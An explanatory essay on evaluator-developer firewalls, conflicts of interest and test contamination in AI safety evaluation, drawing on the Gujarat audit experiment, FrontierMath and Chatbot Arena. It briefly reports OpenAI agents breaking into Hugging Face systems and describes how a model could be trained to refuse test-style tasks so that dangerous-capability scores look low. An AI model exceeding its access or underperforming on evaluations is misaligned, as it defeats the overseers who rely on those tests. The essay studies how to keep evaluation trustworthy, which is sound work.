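# Firewalls between AI safety evaluators and developers, and the case for regulated contact

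## What does a firewall between evaluators and developers separate?

AI safety evaluation means examining AI models, and the companies that build them, for signs that they could cause serious harm. A developer is a company that trains and runs advanced AI models. An evaluator is a person or body that assesses a developer's models or safety practices, and an external evaluator is one outside the company. A firewall is a rule or barrier that stops specified people, money, information or influence from passing from one to the other.

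Evaluators want some separation from developers, because a verdict the developer could have influenced has little credibility. But they also depend on developers to provide the models and information about them, and to fix any faults the evaluators find. The practical dispute is therefore about what a firewall should block and what it should let through.

### Who evaluates, and what they examine

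Developers run their own evaluations, and the field of outside evaluators is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, puts the number at a few dozen organisations worldwide. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, wrote that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. Apollo Research looks for models that could work covertly against their developers' intentions. Commercial firms have also become evaluators. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took on the consultancy Accenture in September 2026. Governments run their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute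 (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists nine countries and the European Union as members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

Much of evaluators' work measures capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Evaluators also study behavioural tendencies, such as whether a model lies or takes on tasks without being asked. They test safeguards by trying to get past the refusals and filters meant to stop misuse. Some examine company practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that testing models is not enough, because harm can arise from a system that a company uses only internally. They say evaluators should also look at information security and at how the company makes safety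 decisions.

A capability test is only as good as its elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods as better prompts, further training, software tools built around the model, and ways of breaking its safeguards. The institute says it has a long way to go before it could claim to elicit a model's full capabilities. This matters for firewalls because the people who know best how to get the most out of a model usually work for its developer.

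### Five channels

Suppose an external evaluator has written 200 unpublished test tasks for AI agents. The tasks form a held-out test, which developers do not see and so cannot use to train or tune a model. A developer asks the evaluator to assess an unreleased model. Five kinds of traffic can pass between the two, and a firewall can block each one separately.

A firewall most obviously separates evaluators from the developer's money and from its power to select them. The developer may pay for the evaluation, and even if it doesn't, it chose the evaluator and can choose another next time. Brundage and colleagues would bar evaluators from holding a direct financial stake in a company they assess, and would have them avoid relying heavily on one client for revenue. They also want payment that does not depend on the result, but they doubt that this is enough, because an evaluator may still believe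 that future work or access depends on a favourable finding.

Test content and findings can pass to the developer. In the example, the evaluator has to send all 200 tasks to the developer's own computers, because an unreleased model normally runs there, and ordinary logging would capture them. If the tasks, or close copies of them, later influence the model's training, which evaluators call contamination, the test loses its value. UK AISI therefore wants non-logging guarantees, and Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's explicit consent. Findings are harder to handle because a developer needs some detail to fix a fault. UK AISI says it still has to work out with companies how much to share, short of its full testing method.

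The model itself and internal information about it pass from the developer to the evaluator. Access ranges from black-box, where the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, to white-box, where it can inspect or alter the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and internal activity. Here the firewall mostly protects the developer, and part of it separates staff within the evaluator's own organization. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, the model gets an animal codename ("playful-panda" is the example), and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what it writes. METR also warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, since each denial narrows down what they might have.

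Information also passes between evaluators and developers when people talk or change jobs. This channel is the hardest to police because a conversation carries information both ways at once. UK AISI nevertheless says a good evaluation needs regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers, before and during the work. Contact also happens outside scheduled meetings. NPR reports that METR disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. The usual rule for job changes is a cooling-off period, a required interval before a person may move between evaluating a developer and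 working for it or for a rival.

The last channel is publication, which both sides may restrict. A developer may have a contractual right to redact specified information from the evaluator's report. According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency but would still withhold sensitive test sets, partly to prevent contamination, because developers can read whatever an evaluator publishes. Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they do not state. In his classification, the withheld secrets are the evaluator's in METR's and UK AISI's dangerous-capability tests, and the company's in METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk.

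### Closing all the channels, or some of them

Total separation closes every channel and leaves the evaluator only what the public can also use. Regulated contact keeps channels open for stated purposes and under conditions such as logging, approval or disclosure. Unregulated contact has no such limits. For the evaluator with the 200 tasks, the three would look roughly like this:

| Channel | Total separation | Regulated contact | Unregulated contact |
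|---|---|---|---|
| Money and selection | The developer neither pays nor picks the evaluator | The developer pays a fee that does not depend on the result, and the evaluator discloses it | The developer picks and pays whom it likes, on private terms |
| Test content and findings | The developer learns what it would learn from any customer or reader | The developer runs the tasks under a promise not to log them | The developer keeps the tasks and may train on them |
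| Model and internal information | The evaluator waits for the public release | The evaluator gets early access for this assessment only | The evaluator gets whatever a friendly contact sends |
| Conversations and staff | None | Named staff answer technical questions; job changes wait out a cooling-off period | Staff talk and change employers freely |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes without asking | The developer corrects errors and may request certain redactions | The developer and the evaluator settle the text between themselves |

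Real arrangements seldom fit in a single column, and outsiders often cannot tell which columns apply. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators generally work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and that in some cases even the evaluator's name is confidential. Such a contract may set rules for every channel, but the public cannot check whether it does.

METR and Apollo Research have similar policies on information but opposite policies on money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns away donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Yet it has worked with unreleased models from several of those companies, and it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of a model. These tokens don't fit neatly into either category, since they are neither cash nor information. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security,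 Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a policy of generally asking the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate, because Apollo believes a working evaluation industry has to pay its evaluators. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the company concerned. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

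METR and Apollo both work closely with developers' confidential information, and both have rules about doing so. Classifying evaluators only as "separate" or "not separate" would mean either treating the two alike or declaring one compromised because of its finances, and neither seems right.

### Independence and isolation

An evaluator is independent if it is free from influence over what it examines and concludes, and isolated if it has no contact with the developer. It can easily be one without the other, though people often argue as if more of one meant more of the other. For example, an evaluator who owns shares in a developer, but has never met anyone there and tests only its public products, is isolated but not independent. Brundage and colleagues ask for the reverse, evaluators who have deep access to non-public information and are free of commercial and political influence. UK AISI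 likewise expects external evaluators to be both an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" to those companies.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four external evaluators provide for embedded assessments, in which the evaluators work inside the company with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the evaluators' teams and can choose which of its employees they speak to. Keeping the evaluators at a distance would not solve this problem. Letting them choose their own team members and interviewees would give them more contact with OpenAI and also make them more independent of it.

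A single agreement can set different rules for different channels. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let Apollo's staff talk to OpenAI researchers but restrict what they can publish from those talks. They may publish what they learn only if they can establish it independently or OpenAI supplies an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so in public.

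Contact could still reduce independence. Months of sharing offices and lunches with developers may well make an evaluator more lenient. But this is a causal claim that needs evidence, and it does not follow from the meanings of "contact" and "independence".

### Fact-finder, judge and adviser

How much contact an evaluator needs also depends on the job. Shlegeris separates generating facts from analysing evidence. A fact-finder establishes something new, such as whether a model can complete a certain kind of cyberattack. A judge decides what the facts, many of them from the developer, imply about overall risk. Shlegeris is not convinced that any one organisation should do both, because the skills seem very different to him. He also suspects that third parties should generate only a small share of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. He finds it odd that Brundage and colleagues,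 among others, don't distinguish between the two jobs.

An evaluator can work from public material alone, but people with inside information may then find its judgments less credible. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated companies, at first marked Google down on security because Google disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, who could see information that the raters could not, then called the ratings less credible. An evaluator with access to a company's confidential information avoids that problem but has to ask readers for more trust.

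The adviser helps the developer with repairs or with better methods. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government evaluators who looked for weaknesses in the company's products and safeguards so that it could fix them. Goodfire, which analyses what goes on inside models and is one of the four evaluators in the November agreements, is close to a pure adviser. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Advice requires candour about exactly what went wrong. The adviser's position becomes awkward if it later returns as a judge and has to grade repairs it suggested, and Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance work and consulting.

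One body often does all three jobs. METR, for example, has published recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for its gpt-oss models (October 2025), a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (June 2026) and several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the latest in November 2026. A firewall that suits METR in one job may be wrong for it in another.

The evaluator with the 200 tasks faces the same difficulty. To report what share of the tasks the model completes, it needs the model, some help with elicitation and a promise about the logs. To judge whether the developer should release the model, it must also read the developer's own test results, safeguard plans and security records, but it need not reveal any tasks. If the developer wants help fixing the model, its engineers will ask to see the tasks on which the model misbehaved, and any tasks they see will no longer be held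 out.

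## Does dependence on developers bias evaluators?

A developer usually chooses its own external evaluators and sometimes pays them. This could bias their findings even if no one lies. For example, evaluators have to decide how long to keep trying to draw a dangerous capability out of a model and how strongly to word a doubtful result. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may make these decisions in the developer's favour without noticing.

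### How dependence could bias a finding

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can bias the result by picking the most lenient firm available, even if that firm treats all its clients alike. Over time, strict firms lose work to lenient ones. Payment makes this worse when the developer only wants a clean report, because a firm can charge less by skipping the expensive parts of an evaluation.

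Brundage and colleagues warn that the hope of working with a developer again affects even an evaluator that takes no fee, because developers take part voluntarily and can withhold their next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

An evaluator may also sell the developer other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. In such cases, a harsh report could cost the evaluator far more than the evaluation fee. Individuals have their own interests too. Koivula and Tlaie mention evaluators who later take jobs at companies they assessed, and developers' former employees who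 still hold shares they cannot yet sell.

Free model access and computing credits create dependence without any payment. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but counts a provider's credits as only partial control. The paper studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that those that designed their own tests but did not control the computers and models needed to run them were never more than partially independent. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which depends on whether an evaluator can keep testing without a provider's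 approval. The study assessed control over the work, so it leaves open whether anyone's findings were wrong.

### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence that such incentives change findings comes from pollution control in India. In 1996 the High Court of the state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable. Most of the plants were in textiles, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants that reported a price had paid only about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not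 taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that fell under the audit rule, about half of them in a randomly chosen treatment group. For those plants, the researchers changed the following:

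- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, on unannounced visits that usually took place within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
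- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also did backchecks at a sample of these control plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

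The control auditors had been inventing results. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% were above it in the backchecks. Most of the reported readings were just below the limit, where a plant attracts little attention from the regulator. The table shows the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
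|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Treatment plants | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms audited both control and treatment plants in the same year and reported more truthfully at the treatment plants, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

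About six months after the last audits, average emissions at treatment plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few control plants with very high readings also account for part of the difference, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme values.

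Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them. They think the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business. Reported pollution in the treatment group rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but this comparison was not randomised.

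Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie, which supported the study, reports in its 2019 brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had still not begun on-site rechecking in 2019. The experiment did not measure how well this weaker version works. Regulators in two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, looked at the model but made no changes.

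### How far this carries over to AI

Auditors in the reformed system still visited each plant for about one day in each of three seasons, on dates arranged in advance, and advised it on pollution control, just as the control auditors did. The reform changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. False reports fell by four-fifths even though this contact continued, so the experiment supports a firewall around payment and selection much more than it supports a ban on contact.

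The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that contact is harmless. The researchers never varied the amount of contact, and friendliness between auditors and managers could explain some of the false reports that remained. Three days of contact a year is also far less than an evaluator has during months inside an AI company. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others arguing that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed, but they were not deeply involved to begin with.

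A pollution reading also has a right answer, which a second team with the same instruments can check a week or two later. Some AI evaluations come close, because a second evaluator could rerun a fixed set of tasks if the first one shares them and the developer keeps the same version of the model available. But nobody can backcheck a judgment that a developer's safety argument is weak, so an accuracy bonus would not make sense for that kind of work. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as the systems under test become more complex.

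The Gujarat regulator also had power over the plants. Around a tenth of them had lost their water or electricity as a penalty at least once in the year before the study, and a plant in the treatment group could not refuse its auditor. In most places, an AI developer can refuse an evaluator assigned by a third party.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over either. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have skipped measurements altogether, in a market where a clean report was cheap to buy. An AI evaluator that publishes under its own name has more to lose from making up results, and is more likely to err by softening its wording or ending a test early. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. But they also believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, and an AI evaluator would need to answer that claim.

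### What AI evaluators depend on

No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for AI evaluators. Their contracts and disclosures show which evaluators depend on which developers, but not whether that dependence ever changed a finding.

METR is funded by donations. It does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts that others make at their direction. It assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Refusing developers' money is expensive. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that METR has to compete with developers for staff, because judging their safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for them.

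Donations also create dependence. Epoch AI is a nonprofit whose work includes a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, on top of $8.5 million in April 2025 and several smaller grants. A donor this large could influence what an organisation works on, but it is not the company being evaluated, so any resulting bias need not favour the developer.

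Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, depends on Anthropic in several ways. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. NPR reports that the partnership is meant to get more businesses to use Anthropic's tools, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Accenture therefore has commercial reasons beyond its fee to want those tools to look safe. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation, which may put some distance between the evaluators and the sales staff, but both belong to the same company.

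A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding and access are not settled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

This shows why rules about revenue are not enough, though it doesn't show that Accenture will evaluate Anthropic leniently. Other fields usually set the limit at 10% or 15% of revenue from one client, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers. A consultancy as large as Accenture would probably pass such a test, while a small specialist with three or four possible clients could easily fail it. A ban on other business with the developer being evaluated would exclude Accenture and leave most specialists unaffected, and it looks like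 the better rule in this case.

METR, SecureBio and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues say the forum's published standard, AEF-1, rules out payment that depends on results, lets evaluators choose their own methods, and requires them to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Adan and colleagues say AEF-1 also sets minimum conditions for access, computing power and time.

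SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, followed the standard when it assessed OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. SecureBio disclosed that it got four, that it had reduced the scope of its work, and that under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The disclosure lets readers judge how much weight to give the result, but it did not get SecureBio more time.

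### Remedies

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms for all evaluation contracts, so that a developer cannot shop around for an evaluator who will accept less access or a weaker right to report. This would help with the problem SecureBio had if evaluators kept to the terms, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable evaluator among those who signed.

Pooled funding goes further because it can stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their 2025 figures. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference.

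This remedy is the closest to what worked in Gujarat, but it lacks some of the experiment's features. Developers would not be required to contribute or to admit the evaluators assigned to them. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Developers would also still control access to their models, so even an evaluator with a secure income could have as much reason as before to stay on good terms with them.

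Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period. Gujarat's old audit system limited an auditor to three consecutive years at a plant, but the reports were still largely false because the plant also chose the next auditor. Rotation probably adds little unless someone other than the developer chooses the next evaluator.

It is harder for a third party to assign evaluators in AI than it was to assign auditors in Gujarat, where the study drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified for the same kind of work. A specialist in biological risk cannot do the work of a specialist in deception, so the fund or a regulator could draw from a short list for each subject. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies to an evaluator who must learn how a developer trains and monitors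 its models.

Brundage and colleagues name other possible payers, including a pool run by a regulator and the business customers who use AI in high-stakes work. They endorse none of these, because there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, but they want to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Cooling-off periods address individuals' interests, and Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in both directions between evaluators and developers. But a long wait would exclude many of the few people who know how frontier models work. As a compromise, they would let recent employees of developers join as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They recognise that a subcontractor could then do all the real work under a nominal lead evaluator, and suggest that requiring the lead to sign the findings might help. Cooling-off periods also put evaluators, but not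 developers, at a disadvantage in hiring, because they make evaluation jobs less attractive to anyone who might later want to work for a developer. METR already struggles to match developers' offers.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals under which governments license private verifiers and developers choose and pay one of them. The essay calls instead for compulsory liability insurance, with insurers replacing hired evaluators. The developer would pay the premium, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the claims, so it would have a reason to examine the developer carefully.

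Relying on insurers works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. Policies have limits, and an insurer has little reason to correctly price a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Koivula and Tlaie, who also see a role for insurers, point out that AI risks are systemic and global, unlike car accidents, and that the incentive depends on clear liability laws. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have been asking governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. An insurer will also usually have to send its own evaluator, who needs the same access and technical help from the developer as any other evaluator.

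### Do evaluators serve the developers?

Some critics within the AI safety field think that better funding rules would not address the main problem. They say evaluators give developers free testing and good publicity, and keep quiet in public for fear of losing access. They object that many evaluators used to work for developers or are friends with people who do. They also argue that evaluation reverses the burden of proof, because outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. Finally, they argue that evaluation draws money and talent away from campaigns for binding regulation, without which no company has to act on a bad result.

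Defenders reply that lawmakers can more easily require evaluations if organisations able to perform them already exist. They think overlapping careers are unavoidable where expertise is scarce, and ask critics to identify specific decisions that evaluators got wrong instead of inferring bias from friendships.

The critics are right about the incentives, and METR says much the same in its own disclosures. It is harder to tell whether evaluators give in to them. METR and Redwood Research documented how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was bad publicity for OpenAI. But OpenAI had let them investigate, and the public cannot see the investigations that developers refused or the criticisms that evaluators chose not to make. The request for particular wrong decisions is therefore fair in principle but hard for any outsider to meet.

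The objection about the burden of proof has little to do with dependence. An evaluator assigned at random and paid from a levy would still have to show that a model was dangerous, unless a law or a company's own policy required the developer to show that it was safe.

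## How much can evaluators tell developers before the tests stop working?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still get a misleading result if the developer has already seen the test. Suppose a model completes 120 of an evaluator's 200 tasks. That score matters only because it suggests how the model would do on thousands of similar tasks that nobody has written. If the 200 tasks have influenced the model, the score may be a poor guide to its performance on the others.

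In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), contamination also includes answers that a model finds during the test, for example by browsing the web. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

### How a test becomes a target

The simplest way to spoil a test is to train the model on its tasks. The model can then memorise the answers, and its score is almost no guide to how well it would do on tasks it hasn't seen. This can happen by accident, because developers train on large parts of the internet, and a test that has leaked onto a web page can end up in the training data without anyone noticing.

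A developer can also train on new tasks in the style of the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured the effect using Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers gave a model a fixed amount of further training and varied how much of the material came from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate test built from the same kind of requests, when none of the material came from the Arena, and 49.9% when 70% did. The extra training did little for the other tasks they looked at.

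A third way needs no training on anything like the test. A developer makes several versions of a model, tests them all and releases the one with the highest score, which is partly luck. Suppose 27 versions can each complete half of all tasks like the 200 in the evaluator's test. If their scores vary independently, the highest will average about 57%, which overstates the released model's true rate by about 7 points.

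Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues noted in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that developers often use capability evaluations to guide the next round of model development, a practice known as "hill-climbing".

Safety test scores can be too high or too low. Training on a test of honesty makes a model look more honest than it is. A developer worried about a test of hacking ability might prefer a low score, and could get one by teaching the model to refuse tasks written in the test's style.

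### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that developers could not train on them. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss them by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper then thanked OpenAI for its support.

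The rest became public in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising and would share without the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to other companies.

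Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath had not known that OpenAI funded it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He explained that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but told only some of them. Meyer (2025) covered the dispute for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

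Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had not yet verified the 25% figure, but he personally believed it and thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its earlier model o1.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion wanted the promise in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that even a written promise would not reassure them much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't prevent hill-climbing, in which a developer that holds the problems can score every small experimental model on them and keep whatever changes help. Such frequent testing is much more useful to a developer than an occasional result from an outside evaluator.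 OpenAI's denial, if accurate, rules out hill-climbing too, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

The dispute produced no evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. The harm was that Epoch AI could not vouch for the most prominent score on its own test. The planned holdout of 50 problems was a sensible but limited fix. A model with a true rate of 25% would often score six percentage points higher or lower on it by chance, so the holdout could expose a badly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one. OpenAI would also have the problems themselves, and could in principle solve them or write similar ones.

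### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a score for each model. Singh and colleagues examined about two million of its comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the organisers let a few developers test many unnamed versions in private and publish only the score they preferred. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. They found none from academic labs.

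To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a developer allowed to keep the better score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the benefit of testing more versions, but this is weaker evidence than the test with identical copies because the figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for twenty.

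Private testing also gave developers training data. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena receives every request users send to that model, and running more versions brings in more requests. When Singh and colleagues increased their versions from one to three, their share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has a legitimate purpose, since it lets Arena users try models still in development without revealing whose they are. The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not work out how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena, and the study began after they suspected that the Arena was showing Cohere's models to users too rarely.

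Singh and colleagues would keep private testing but regulate it. They want the organisers to publish every score, with no retractions, and to set a public limit such as three private versions per developer at a time. The organisers could also discard the private votes and rate the chosen version from scratch after its release. This would remove the luck from the score, but the developer would keep the requests it had collected.

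### Measuring what feedback gives away

Both disputes depend on how much a developer learned from a test, and information theory offers a way to count this. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, asked how far a system's results on the data it learned from can differ from its results on new data. For an evaluator, the "data" is the test, and the "learning" is everything the developer does with the feedback to produce its next model. If each task gives a score between 0 and 1, their result is:

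expected gap ≤ √(I / 2n)

The gap is the difference between the model's score on the test and its average score over all tasks of that kind. n is the number of independently drawn tasks. I is the amount of information about the test that has reached the model, measured in nats. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, or about 0.69 nats.

If a model is developed without any information about the test, the gap between its measured and true performance will be zero on average. Feedback can create a gap only by helping the developer tailor the model to the particular tasks in the test. The less information the developer has, the less precisely it can do this. Tailoring also has less effect on a large test, because the quirks of individual tasks average out. To halve the maximum gap, an evaluator must use four times as many tasks or release a quarter as much information.

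An evaluator can limit I by limiting what it is able to say. If its reply can take k different forms, the reply carries at most ln k nats, and the nats from successive rounds add up. Suppose the evaluator tests ten successive models on the same 200 tasks and reports back each time:

- With only a pass or a fail each time, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of replies. The natural logarithm of 1,024 is 6.9, so the gap is at most √(6.9/400), or 0.13.
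- With exact scores, each reply can be any number from 0 to 200 and carries up to 5.3 nats. Ten replies carry up to 53 nats, and the gap is at most √(53/400), or 0.36.

The same calculation works for other kinds of feedback:

| Feedback in each of ten rounds | Most information passed (nats) | Ceiling on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Pass or fail | 6.9 | 0.13 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 10% | 24 | 0.24 |
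| Exact score | 53 | 0.36 |
| Pass or fail for each task | 1,386 | None (the formula gives more than 1) |

These figures are upper limits. A developer that ignored the feedback would produce no gap at all, and a real developer is unlikely to use all the information perfectly. The limit is also lower if the developer stops as soon as it passes. Only eleven histories are then possible (a first pass in one of the ten rounds, or no pass), which allows at most 2.4 nats and a gap of 0.08. Sometimes the actual gap is close to the limit. Choosing among 27 finished versions by their scores uses at most ln 27, or 3.3 nats, which limits the gap to 0.09. In the earlier example with 27 equally good versions, the gap was about 0.07.

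The calculation assumes that the evaluator draws the tasks independently from a common source. If the 200 tasks are 20 templates with ten minor variations each, n could in effect be as low as 20, which would raise the ceiling for pass/fail verdicts from 0.13 to 0.42. It also assumes that I includes everything the developer learned, by whatever route. If the developer's servers logged the tasks, or an evaluator described one over lunch, counting only the official replies gives a ceiling that is too low.

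The formula also describes an average over many possible tests, and any single test has ordinary sampling error too. Xu and Raginsky's second bound, on the average size of the gap regardless of direction, comes to 0.14 for the verdicts and 0.37 for the exact scores.

The bound does not protect against training on look-alike tasks. A developer that trains on thousands of tasks in the evaluator's style may raise its model's true performance on such tasks, so measured and true performance agree. The model may still be no better at anything else, as with the ArenaHard result. A test can therefore stop being useful once the developer knows what sort of task to expect, even if the evaluator keeps every task secret.

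### A holdout that can answer many questions

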